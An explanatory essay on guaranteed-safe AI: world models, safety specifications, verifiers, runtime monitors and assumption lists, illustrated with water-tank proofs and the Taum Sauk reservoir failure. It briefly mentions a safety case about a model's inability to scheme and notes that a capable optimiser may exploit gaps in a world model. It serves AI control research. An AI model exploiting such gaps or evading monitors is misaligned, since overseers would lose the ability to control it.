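# How to judge whether a domain can be modelled well enough for AI safety guarantees

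## What a model-based guarantee promises and what it needs from a domain

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. The AI may be a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Before its actions take effect, a separate program checks that they are acceptable according to a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, and blocks them if the check fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family.

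Advocates of model-based guarantees object that testing can find failures but cannot show that there are none. ChatGPT's developer evaluated it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A proof covers every case included in its description of the world, even cases no tester thought of. Advocates have therefore looked for domains that people can describe well enough. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists energy grid balancing, supply chain management, clinical trial design, and secure software and hardware as candidates, though it has since moved its own demonstrations to cybersecurity.

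### The three parts

A guaranteed-safe system needs three things besides the AI. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how part of the world changes, including in response to the AI's actions. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Together they produce a *model-based guarantee*, which is a proof or probability bound that holds if the world model's assumptions hold.

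Take a controller that fills a town's water tank. The specification is that the water stays between 1 and 9 metres deep. Each hour the controller lets in anything from 0 to 2 metres of water, and the town draws anything from 0 to 2 metres. The world model is one line: the level next hour equals the level now, plus inflow, minus draw. Suppose the controller shuts the valve above 7 metres, opens it fully below 3, and lets in 1 metre otherwise. The verifier then has a short job:

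- Above 7 metres the level can only stay put or fall by up to 2, so it ends between 5 and 9.
- Below 3 metres it can only stay put or rise by up to 2, so it ends between 1 and 5.
- In between it moves by at most 1, so it ends between 2 and 8.

If the tank starts an hour inside the permitted band, it ends the hour inside it, whatever the town does. The controller is therefore safe for as long as it runs.

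Then a main bursts, and 3 metres of water leave the tank in an hour. The draw is a *disturbance*, an influence that the controller does not choose. The proof is still valid, but the draw has left its *assumed range*, the limits set for it in the model. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is meant to prevent this by requiring the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than will happen. It also allows the verifier to return a guarantee weaker than certainty, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

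Finding proofs used to require the most effort, but AI systems are now taking over that work. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's thesis of May 2026, that as proof search scales up, trust in a guarantee depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

### Why a claim about outcomes needs a model

Some useful properties need no world model. Anyone with the tank controller's code can prove that it never sends the valve a command outside the range 0 to 2, because this property relates only the program's inputs to its outputs. Proving that the tank never overflows requires a model of the tank as well, because that property relates inputs to outcomes, and the code doesn't describe how the tank behaves.

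Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrated the difference with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. The people assessing the threat disbelieved the signal, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argued that proving the program correct would not have helped, because its designers would have based both the program and the specification on a model that omitted the moon. He also observed that designers who find the outside world hard to specify are tempted to specify internal actions instead. They then prove that a certain line goes up by 3 volts, when people care whether missiles launch only if the attack is real.

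*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the software would not fail through bugs of its own, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so flawless code would still leave about four fifths of it.

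### Six levels of world model

In machine learning, "world model" more commonly means a learned internal representation that lets an AI system anticipate change instead of merely reacting to data. Zou (2026) uses the term this way in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. Such a representation can serve as a world model in a safety guarantee, but it ranks near the bottom of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues drew up. The descriptions of the levels below follow theirs; the tank examples are illustrations.

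| Level | What the guarantee relies on | The water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No world model. Assumptions are implicit in the training data. | A controller trained on ten years of tank logs and switched on |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next level and that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by humans | A system that proposes many accounts of tank and town, with the water engineers' own account ranking well among them |
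| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-written, that experts have audited in full | The tank equation and a demand forecast that engineers have gone through line by line |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws | The tank equation with a proof, starting from physics, that the real level always lies among those the equation allows |
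| 5 | No world model. The specification must hold in every possible world. | "The valve command is always between 0 and 2", whatever happens outside |

At Level 4, a model is a "sound abstraction" if it leaves out nothing that can physically happen, though it may include things that never do. More precisely, whenever the physics can take one detailed state to another in one step, the model must permit a step between the coarse descriptions of those two states.

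The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would give *if they succeeded*, not by how accurate their models are. A Level 1 simulator may predict the tank very accurately, while a Level 3 model may have passed its audit despite containing a bad demand forecast. At higher levels, other people are better able to find such mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a learned model's safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Average error can also mislead because it is calculated from the states in the simulator's data, and a controller that plans with the simulator may steer into states that the data hardly contain. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to narrow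 this gap by joining learned models whose abstraction error people can measure to a symbolic version that a verifier can work on. This is still mostly a research agenda.

For most physical domains, Level 3 is the realistic target. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built engineering models, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers audit such models closely but seldom derive them from fundamental physics by formal proof. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physical laws don't supply and somebody has to measure. A single system can also mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

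### Models that give a set of possibilities

The tank model is *nondeterministic*. It gives a set of possible next states, without probabilities, and the verifier must show safety for all of them. The term comes from automata theory and does not mean "random". A *probabilistic* model of the same tank might put the draw at 1 metre on average, with a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding 2 metres in a given hour, and the verifier would return a probability of staying inside the band.

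Probabilities are useful where frequencies are stable and someone has measured them. If there is no sound basis for the numbers, a range is better than an invented distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest using nondeterminism for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both legibly and accurately.

Their formal definition accommodates both. A world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)),

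where S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) stands for all probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state comes next, and 𝒫 for sets of these. Given a state and an action, then, the model returns a *set of distributions*. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. A larger set expresses doubt about the probabilities themselves, for instance that the average draw lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres.

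Assuming a wider range can make safety impossible to prove. After the burst main, an engineer might widen the assumed range of the draw to 3 metres an hour. This makes the model harder to falsify, but no controller can then guarantee safety. Even with the valve fully open, the tank can lose a metre an hour, so it can go from 5 metres to empty in five hours. The operator needs a bigger pipe or a weaker specification. A range therefore has to be wide enough to be true but narrow enough to leave the controller a safe choice, and in some domains no such range exists.

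### How small the error has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for converting uncertainty about the model into uncertainty about the guarantee. If the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, given that it has been right so far, then the model is right over the whole period with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. A policy that the verifier has proved safe according to the model is then safe in the real world with at least that probability. The real probability may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

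A nondeterministic model is wrong when the real next state lies outside the set it permits. Suppose this happens with the tank in one hour out of 10,000, or about once in fourteen months. If the hours are independent, the probability that the model is never wrong over a day is 0.9999²⁴, or about 0.998. Over a year of 8,760 hours, it is about 0.42.

| Horizon | Hourly steps | Guarantee if e = 0.0001 | e needed for 99% |
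|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 0.998 | 0.00042 |
| One week | 168 | 0.983 | 0.000060 |
| 30 days | 720 | 0.931 | 0.000014 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.42 | 0.00000115 |

A 99% guarantee for a year thus requires a model that is wrong for about one hour in a century. That level of assurance may be more than anyone needs against a late delivery, but it is poor against a regional blackout. Reducing the annual risk to one in a million would require an e of roughly one in nine billion per hour.

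Observation alone will rarely support such figures. To show with 95% confidence that e is below 0.00000115, an operator would have to watch the tank for about 2.6 million hours (300 years) without seeing an error. The evidence has to come instead from many similar tanks, a conservation law, or an assumed range so wide that physical limits enforce it.

The formula assumes a new chance of error at each step, but a model can also be wrong from the start. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used particle-physics experiments to show that the chance of a flaw in the theory, model or calculation limits how far a very small risk estimate can be trusted. If there is a 5% chance that the argument for e = 0.00000115 is unsound, and nobody knows what would happen in that case, the year's guarantee drops from 0.99 to about 0.94. Shortening the horizon does not reduce that 5%.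 The error rate e also depends on the controller, not just the domain. A capable optimiser or an attacker may find and use exactly the situations in which the model fails, so an error rate measured under the old human operators may no longer hold.

Some of this loss can be recovered during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a *runtime monitor*, which checks that observations still agree with the model's assumptions, and a *fallback*, a simple and trusted way of reaching a safe state. Suppose the monitor catches 99 of every 100 model errors in time for the fallback to work. This effectively reduces an e of 0.0001 to 0.000001, and the guarantee for the year rises from 0.42 to 0.99. They also suggest deploying the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. Renewal alone doesn't improve the guarantee for the year, because 365 daily guarantees of 0.9976 (the 0.998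 above, less coarsely rounded) multiply out to the same 0.42. It helps if each renewal brings new measurements that lower e, or if the operator actually stops when the check fails.

A domain is suitable for model-based guarantees when people can bound the model's error tightly enough for the time horizon and the harm in question, so the same tank may qualify over a day but not over a year.

### Whether any physical model can earn such confidence

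Dickson argues that physical domains cannot be modelled well enough for safety guarantees, at least in the near term and for the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to symbol systems, he says, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to start from. Even with such rules, a proof would need measurements of the starting state that are usually impossible to get. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless, for example, would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes of simulated time for one minimal cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. He adds that self-driving car companies have had enough money and motive to pursue proofs of safety, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. For physical systems, he says, engineers have estimates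 of failure rates, based mostly on past results.

The argument is older than AI safety. Smith held that computer science has a precise theory of how programs relate to models but none of how models relate to the world, and that simulations cannot fill the gap because they are built from the same models. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further and called program verification impossible in principle, saying that it confused mathematical knowledge with empirical knowledge. Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physics is full of theorems about planets and black holes, all of which are theorems about models. Newton's models, he notes, were accurate enough to land a man on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument refutes only someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system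 kernel, still test the parts that their proofs assume to be correct.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework who now directs the British programme, replied to Dickson's essay in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main argument is that the model can include uncertainty. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without anyone knowing the temperature. A specification often needs only a bound like this, in which case complete data on the starting state are unnecessary. For the virus, it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

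The logic is right, and it refutes the claim that a guarantee needs an exact model. But it does not show that a true and useful range exists in any given domain, and the critics have the stronger case on the biological example, because predicting every relevant protein interaction is itself an unsolved scientific problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the biology that such proposals need to a thousand years of progress, and in a comment on Ammann's essay he dismissed the idea that useful sound approximations are feasible. In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, defended the DNA proposal differently. In his version, a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing else. That is far more achievable, because it replaces a claim about outcomes with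 one much closer to outputs, but the proof does not cover the biology the board relies on to draw up its list.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that the objection applies to any method of making AI safe, since every method relies on beliefs about the world that may be false. They say a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can criticize them. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers testing, since test results also hold only while conditions resemble the test. But a method can be better than the alternatives and still fall short of 99% over a year. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a harmful plan has to work only once, along one path, whereas a guarantee has to hold along every path. The model inside the AI may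 also be one that no human can audit.

Omohundro's example of bridges, in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is more persuasive. About five million bridges are in use. Engineers design them with equations, tables of material properties and a knowledge of where those equations stop being valid, and the resulting models are far more accurate and durable than rough, short-term approximations. According to the framework paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once the theory had matured. Dickson could rightly reply that 0.4% is an estimate, but it is good enough for people to rely on when they drive across a bridge. Much of this part of the disagreement is over the word "guarantee", which critics take to mean zero failures and the framework defines as a bound relative to a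 model. Bridges are a favourable case, though, because they stand still, have generous safety margins and do not choose actions.

The critics show that a proof does not supply evidence about the world, so anyone who offers a guarantee must also argue for e. The defenders show that this argument does not require a perfect model, and that engineers in some fields have made it successfully. Neither point settles whether electricity grids or clinical trials can be modelled well enough. Ammann limits the approach to domains that have solid science behind them and are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, and she rules out chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about advanced AI in general when discussing importance. This complaint weakens the case for guaranteed-safe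 AI as a remedy for AI risk as a whole, but it has much less force against using the approach in a domain that someone has examined and found suitable.

Smith was sceptical, but he thought some domains were more "systematic" than others, meaning that people can clearly define their objects and relationships in advance. He gave warehouse inventories and the flight paths of incoming aircraft as examples, and contrasted them with negotiation and teaching. The warehouse example shows how much such a judgement can depend on appearances. The stock is easy to count, but a model also has to account for the customers whose orders deplete it.

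## Stating the task and listing its assumptions

### ARIA's seven criteria

In August 2024, ARIA offered £5.4m to about ten teams to prepare guaranteed-safe AI for use in a real industry. Its call for proposals lists seven criteria that an area would probably have to meet to suit an early demonstration.

| Criterion | What ARIA looked for | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The same type of problem comes in versions from simple to complex | Running the research |
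| Known in principle | No unsolved science at the centre of the problem, and no great difficulty in measuring it | The model |
| Predictable in principle | Sensitivity to the starting state does not swamp the prediction | The model |
| Need for high trust | Unreliability is what keeps AI out of the area today | Value |
| Absence of bias | The data and any language models bring in no systematic bias, or the team has a plan to deal with it | The model and its fairness |
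| Large-scale relevance | Success would be worth billions of pounds | Value |
| Existing baseline | People already predict or control the thing somehow | Measuring progress |

Only the criteria "known in principle" and "predictable in principle" directly concern whether anyone could build a trustworthy model. ARIA wanted domains that are difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts", not because the science is incomplete. The need for trust and the economic scale indicate how valuable success would be, but a domain can rank high on both even if nobody can model it. A great need for trust makes modelling harder, because more critical uses tolerate less error.

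The other three help indirectly. On scalability, Dalrymple described five sizes of problem in the first version of the programme's thesis: almost trivial, solvable but tricky, routine for existing methods, at the limit of current practice, and large enough to change the field. A research programme needs easy problems to start on, and a team that works up to harder ones can see where its model begins to fail. An existing baseline gives a new system a standard to beat, and it usually leaves operating records that the team can check a model against. On bias, Dalrymple warned that even a fully transparent model has free parameters. In an area such as crime, these parameters and the model's structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice.

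None of the seven mentions *strategic behaviour*, which is when people or firms change what they do, in their own interest, in response to the controller or its rules. Suppose a grid controller pays households to use less electricity at peak times than they normally do. Some households may then use more on ordinary days, so that they have more to cut. Electricity meters measure all of this accurately, and no unsolved physics is involved. A strict reader could say that this case fails the "known in principle" criterion, since there is no scientific consensus on how people will exploit a rule that does not exist yet. But an applicant with ten years of good meter data could honestly claim to meet that criterion, because all the data were collected before the controller was introduced.

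ARIA wrote the criteria to choose demonstrations that could succeed within a four-year programme. It has since dropped the planned second round for physical applications. The seven criteria are a reasonable first filter, but an area can meet all of them and still be impossible to model well enough.

### One decision task, not an industry

ARIA's call lists candidate domains under twenty headings, including real-time power dispatch, railway signals, mobile-phone networks, vaccine supply, medical devices, clinical trials, epidemiology, construction schedules, aircraft, water systems and the long-term planning of research and development. ARIA described them only as areas it was exploring, and some fit its own criteria poorly. The list includes weather prediction, although weather is a standard example of sensitivity to the starting state. It also includes the design of personalised school curricula,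 although Smith had picked teaching as an example of an unsystematic domain. Ammann kept most of the candidates in the thesis of May 2026 but left out the seven criteria.

A heading on this list is too broad to judge. Under energy alone, ARIA named five kinds of work:

- balancing supply and demand in real time
- monitoring and stabilising the grid's phase
- forecasting demand
- keeping models of the network up to date as people install rooftop solar panels
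- planning new transmission lines.

Real-time balancing runs over seconds to hours and acts on equipment that engineers have measured. Transmission planning runs over decades and depends on where firms will build factories and what Parliament will subsidise. Forecasting involves no action, so a verifier has no plan to check until somebody uses the forecast to make a decision. Updating network models is necessary for balancing the grid well. The question "Is the electricity grid suitable?" therefore has no answer, but "can a controller set the output of these twelve generators every five minutes for the next day without overloading a line?" may have one. ARIA invited products "for specific tasks in a specific sector", and a specific task is the right unit to assess. The task includes its time horizon, because a model good enough for a day may not be good enough for a year.

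Vague task descriptions have already caused trouble for reviewers of AI systems. Google DeepMind published a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, to show that one of its models was incapable of scheming against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers had no model of the system and could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it. DeepMind gave the setting as "internal deployment", without full details of which teams would use the model, for what, and under whose oversight. The review recommends that reviewers obtain models of the system and its environment, including any models the developers assumed but did not write down.

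### What a task statement contains

Software engineers worked out a form for such statements in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes it as

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true of the world. E is a set of assertions about the world that hold whatever the machine does. S describes how the machine behaves where it interacts with the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S without further knowledge of the environment. In the vocabulary of guaranteed-safe AI, R is the safety specification, E is the world model with its assumptions, and S is what the controller does. (Jackson calls S "the specification", which is easy to confuse with the safety specification, R.) Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, holds that requirements concern only the environment.

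The words "no further knowledge" make the form useful for judging a domain, because any fact about the world that the proof relies on has to be in E. Once the proof is complete, E lists everything the guarantee depends on, and people who know the domain can review it even if they can't follow the proof.

Jackson insists on keeping R and E separate because R expresses wishes and E expresses facts. "The town never draws more than 100 cubic metres an hour" is a fact if the pipes can carry no more, but a wish if the water company is relying on people to obey a hosepipe ban. If E includes a wish, the proof is still valid, but the tank may run dry.

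The facts must also be ones that will hold once the machine is running. Jackson notes that installing a system often changes its surroundings, and that changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. An assertion drawn from last year's records describes the world before the controller was installed. This seldom matters for a pump or a pipe, but it may matter a great deal for drivers, customers or traders.

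Each term in the statement needs a rule for recognising what it refers to. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control-panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The designers had wired the light to show whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson traces the mistake to the lack of a clear rule for what "valve shut" meant. Similarly, "the level in the tank" could mean the gauge reading, the true volume of water, or the volume available to the town above the silt.

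Writing the task down sometimes shows at once that no controller can do it. Jackson's example is a lift that must cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but an ordinary lift cannot tell which passenger pressed which button or who has left. Better software would not help, so the owner would have to install new equipment or drop the requirement.

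### A water tank and its proof

A second water tank, with numbers invented for the purpose, shows the whole procedure.

| Item | The tank |
|---|---|
| State | The volume of water, at most 1,000 m³ |
| Action space | Once an hour, set the pump to deliver 120 m³ an hour or nothing |
| Disturbance and assumed range | Demand, between 40 and 100 m³ an hour at every moment |
| Measurement | A reading within b m³ of the true volume |
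| Starting state | Between 400 and 800 m³ |
| Controller | Start the pump if the reading is below 400, stop it if the reading is above 800, otherwise leave it as it was |
| Safety specification | At least 200 m³ always remains in reserve |
| Horizon | One year |

While the pump runs, the tank gains between 20 and 80 m³ an hour, because the pump delivers more than the town can draw. While the pump is off, the tank loses between 40 and 100 m³ an hour. These two facts are enough to prove that the volume always stays between 300 − b and 880 + b.

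- **The lower limit.** The volume can fall only in an hour when the pump is off. The pump is off only if the reading at the start of that hour was at least 400, so the true volume was at least 400 − b. The town then takes at most 100, which leaves at least 300 − b.
- **The upper limit.** The volume can rise only in an hour when the pump is on. The pump is on only if the reading was at most 800, so the true volume was at most 800 + b. The tank then gains at most 80, which brings it to at most 880 + b.

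The tank level starts inside the range and cannot leave it in any one hour, so it stays inside as long as the assumptions hold. The reserve is safe if 300 − b is at least 200, that is, if the sensor is never wrong by more than 100 m³. Avoiding overflow allows a slightly larger error, since 880 + b stays within 1,000 for any b up to 120.

The limit of 100 on the sensor error is real, not a product of over-cautious reasoning. Suppose the sensor reads 110 too high when the tank holds 290. The reading is 400, the pump stays off, the town draws 100, and 190 remain. A proof that returned a much smaller limit than the true one would make the domain look worse than it is, so it is worth looking for a failing case like this one before attributing a strict limit to the tank itself.

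The proof needs the words "at every moment" in the demand row. If only the hourly total had to lie between 40 and 100 m³, the town could take 100 m³ in the first few minutes. A tank holding 250 m³ with the pump running would then drop to about 150 before recovering to 270 by the end of the hour. The hourly readings would be acceptable, even though the tank had been below its reserve for part of the hour.

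The proof would still hold if an AI controlled the pump while the reading was between 400 and 800, however opaque its reasoning, as long as a simple program kept the pump on below 400 and off above 800. The proof requires only those two rules. Leaving the pump alone in the middle band just saves it from switching too often, so an AI could instead run it when electricity is cheap. The estimates of how often the assumptions fail might not carry over, though, because an AI that responds to prices may start and stop the pump several times a day, and frequent switching makes a pump break down more often.

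### The assumption list

The proof shows that the reserve is safe if E is true. An *assumption list* gives everything that must be true of the world for a guarantee to apply, with an estimate of how often each item fails. The list for the tank might look like this, with made-up rates.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Probability of failing during a year |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is within 100 m³ of the true volume | The sensor sticks or comes loose | 0.001 |
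| Demand stays between 40 and 100 m³ an hour | A heatwave, or a new factory | 0.02 |
| Water leaves the tank only through demand | A main bursts | 0.05 |
| The pump delivers 120 m³ an hour when on and nothing when off | The motor fails, or the power does | 0.01 |

A real list would also include the starting volume, which somebody can check on the day, and the assumption that the controller runs the program covered by the proof. Leaving an assumption out has the same effect on the arithmetic as giving it a zero probability of being false.

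People tend to leave items like the burst main off the list because the equation for the tank looks like simple bookkeeping. Jackson gives the example of a warehouse, where the *expected* stock is by definition everything received minus everything issued, and the *actual* stock is what someone would find by counting. Saying that the two are equal is a claim about the world, namely that no goods are stolen, evaporate or spontaneously appear.

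Each probability needs its own evidence. A water company may have decades of records on burst mains, which would make the 0.05 easy to support. The sensor's 0.001 is harder to support, because 95% confidence would require about 3,000 sensor-years without a failure. The 0.001 also holds only if someone maintains the sensor.

The Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, which a power company filled using pumps, shows how such a figure can go out of date. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), company representatives who visited in September 2005 found water pouring over the edge. Divers then found that several sensor housings had come loose, which made the water-level readings too low. On 14 December the sensors again failed to show that the reservoir was full. ASDSO's *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History* records that the last pump kept running until water had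 been overflowing for six or seven minutes. The embankment gave way, and a flood that peaked at over 8,000 m³ a second destroyed most of a state park and injured five people. Water Power Magazine reported that staff of the state's utility regulator found the company had known for more than two months that the sensors were unreliable and had not repaired them.

The made-up tank would fail in the same way. If its sensor came loose and read 150 m³ too low, the pump could still be running with 950 m³ in the tank. An hour later the total could reach 1,030 m³, and the 1,000 m³ tank would overflow even though the controller had followed its rule exactly. An operator who had seen the loose sensor in September would have had to replace the 0.001 on the list with a value close to 1. The list is of little use unless somebody has the job of revising it and the authority to stop the controller. Dalrymple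 and colleagues likewise warn that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time.

### Adding up what is uncertain

The simplest way to combine the items is the *union bound*. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

To see why, imagine a thousand tanks running for a year. On average the sensor assumption fails at 1 of them, the demand assumption at 20, the no-leak assumption at 50 and the pump assumption at 10. If these 81 failures all happen at different tanks, 81 tanks lose their guarantee. If some happen at the same tank, fewer tanks do, because the total includes that tank more than once. So the probability that a tank's guarantee lapses at some time in the year is at most 0.081, and the reserve is safe all year with a probability of at least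 0.919. Spread evenly over the year, 0.081 is a model error of about one in 100,000 per hour.

The union bound does not require the failures to be independent. If they were, the exact probability of at least one failure would be 1 − (0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99), or 0.079, which is only slightly below the bound. If they tend to happen together, as when a heatwave raises demand and also cracks the ground around the mains, the true probability is lower still, but it can't be lower than that of the most likely single failure, 0.05.

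Independence does matter for backup equipment. The guarantee lapses if *any* item on the list fails, but a pair of redundant sensors fails only if *both* do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the usual calculation from fault trees, a standard tool in safety engineering. If two redundant parts each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². For two sensors at 0.001 each, that is one in a million. Without independence, the probability could be as high as 0.001, the same as for one sensor. Taum Sauk had several sensors, but more than one housing had come loose, and the separate emergency sensors were set too high to be effective. If an estimate relies on multiplying small probabilities, the assumption list should therefore include "these parts do not fail from a common cause", with its own probability.

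With the sum in hand, an engineer can see where effort would pay.

| Change | Bound on the yearly probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.081 |
| A sensor ten times as reliable | 0.0801 |
| A sensor that never fails | 0.080 |
| Half as many burst mains | 0.056 |

Replacing old pipes helps much more than the better sensor, which makes almost no difference. The weakest assumption largely determines the overall probability of failure, which lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of them all. With four assumptions, that sum is at most four times the largest. This rule becomes less helpful as the list grows, since the probabilities for fifty assumptions at 0.002 each add up to 0.1, though no single assumption looks weak.

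An engineer can sometimes weaken an assumption instead of repairing the equipment. Suppose half the bursts are small and add no more than 20 m³ an hour to what the town draws. If the model allows the total outflow to reach 120, the pump can still keep up, and the lower limit on the volume becomes 280 − b. The reserve stays safe as long as the sensor is never wrong by more than 80, where the previous limit was 100. The proof now covers small bursts, so the item for mains drops to 0.025 and the total to 0.056. However, the sensor has to be more accurate, so its own probability of failure may rise a little. Large bursts still outrun the pump, and the operator has to isolate the pipe.

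The reserve will often remain intact even when an assumption fails, because many bursts will happen when the tank is nearly full and a crew will isolate them in time. To count this in the guarantee, the operator has to add the crew to the model, with an assumption about how quickly it arrives and a probability that it is late.

Because the items add up, strong features cannot make up for a weak one. This counts against the common practice of choosing between projects by averaging each candidate's scores on several criteria. The tank would score well because its physics is simple, its proof is complete, its sensor is excellent and its pump is reliable. One poor mark for old pipes would barely lower the average. ARIA was right to expect a suitable area to meet its criteria together. But passing every criterion does not measure how often an area's assumptions fail, and that rate could differ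 a hundredfold between two areas that both pass.

It is more useful to start from the acceptable probability of failure and work backwards. If the town can accept losing its reserve once in twenty years, the probabilities on the list must add up to no more than 0.05 a year, and burst mains alone account for all of that. If the town wants 99% confidence for each year, the total must not exceed 0.01. The pump alone accounts for that much, so the operator would have to improve the pump, the pipes and the forecast of peak demand, but could leave the sensor as it is.

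## Checking the laws: identities, physics and fitted relations

### Three kinds of equation

Some equations in a world model are more trustworthy than others. An *identity*, such as "stock now equals stock before plus inflow minus outflow", is true by conservation or by definition. A *physical law* is a regularity that experiments have repeatedly confirmed, within known limits. A *fitted relation* is an equation whose form or numbers were estimated from data, and it may change. Most models mix all three. A bioreactor model, for example, combines exact mass balances with fitted cell growth rates, while power flows in a grid follow mostly from circuit laws.

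The 1,000 m³ water tank has all three kinds too:

| Statement | Kind | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Water at the end of the hour = water at the start + all inflow − all outflow | Identity | The model may omit a flow |
| Pressure at the bottom = density × gravity × depth, which lets a gauge infer the level | Physical law | It holds for still water of known density, and silt changes the density |
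| The pump delivers 120 m³ an hour | Fitted relation | Pumps wear out |
| The town draws between 40 and 100 m³ an hour | Fitted range | A factory opens |

Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues think its best theories are completely accurate in some domains. They would require, in the safety specification, that the system never leave those domains. For the tank, the specification might require that the water never freeze.

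An engineer can find out which statements the safety claim depends on by weakening each one until the proof breaks. Suppose the sensor is never wrong by more than 50 m³. The reserve stays safe if the pump delivers only 100 m³ an hour instead of 120, because that still matches the town's peak draw. It also stays safe if the peak draw rises to 120, or if 20 m³ an hour leaks away. But these changes all use the same margin of 20 m³ an hour, so if the pump wears down to 110 and the peak draw grows to 110, no margin is left. The claim therefore depends mainly on the difference between two fitted numbers, even though an exact identity connects them.

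### A missing term

Suppose a pipe cracks and the tank loses 50 m³ an hour while the town draws its maximum of 100. The sensor is exact, and the tank starts at 400 m³ with the pump off. Since the level is not below 400 m³, the pump stays off for the first hour.

| | Pump during the hour | Level in the model | Level in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 400 | 400 |
| After 1 hour | Off | 300 | 250 |
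| After 2 hours | On | 320 | 220 |
| After 3 hours | On | 340 | 190 |

The reserve of 200 m³ runs out within three hours, even though the controller followed its rule and the pump worked. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a tank that loses water to the town and nowhere else.

The identity also still holds, since 400 plus 0 minus 150 is 250. The mistake was to write "demand" instead of "all outflow". A model's version of an identity can be missing a term, even though the identity itself is always true. The check is therefore to list everything that can cross the system's boundary, including leaks, theft, evaporation and overflow.

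Economists include a term for the remainder in their accounts. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, writes that national saving minus national investment equals the current account balance (roughly, the trade balance plus net foreign income) after an adjustment for "statistical discrepancies". A water company could likewise add a term for unexplained losses. It would need to assume a range for that term, because a model that allowed a remainder of any size would fit every possible reading and so couldn't support a guarantee. The pump can keep up with losses of 0 to 20 m³ an hour, as it can with small bursts. A range of 0 to 50 includes losses that are too large for the pump, so somebody would have to be able to detect the leak and isolate it in time.

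### Same identities, different outcomes

Even a complete identity leaves most of the future undetermined. *National Accounts as a Stock-Flow Consistent System, Part 1* (2020) describes how to model a whole economy by setting out the stocks and flows, counting the variables and the identities, and then giving each unknown either an identity or a behavioural equation. The count shows how many unknowns the identities leave undetermined. For the tank, the next level, the inflow and the outflow are three unknowns, and the identity settles only one of them, so the pump figure and the demand range must constrain the other two.

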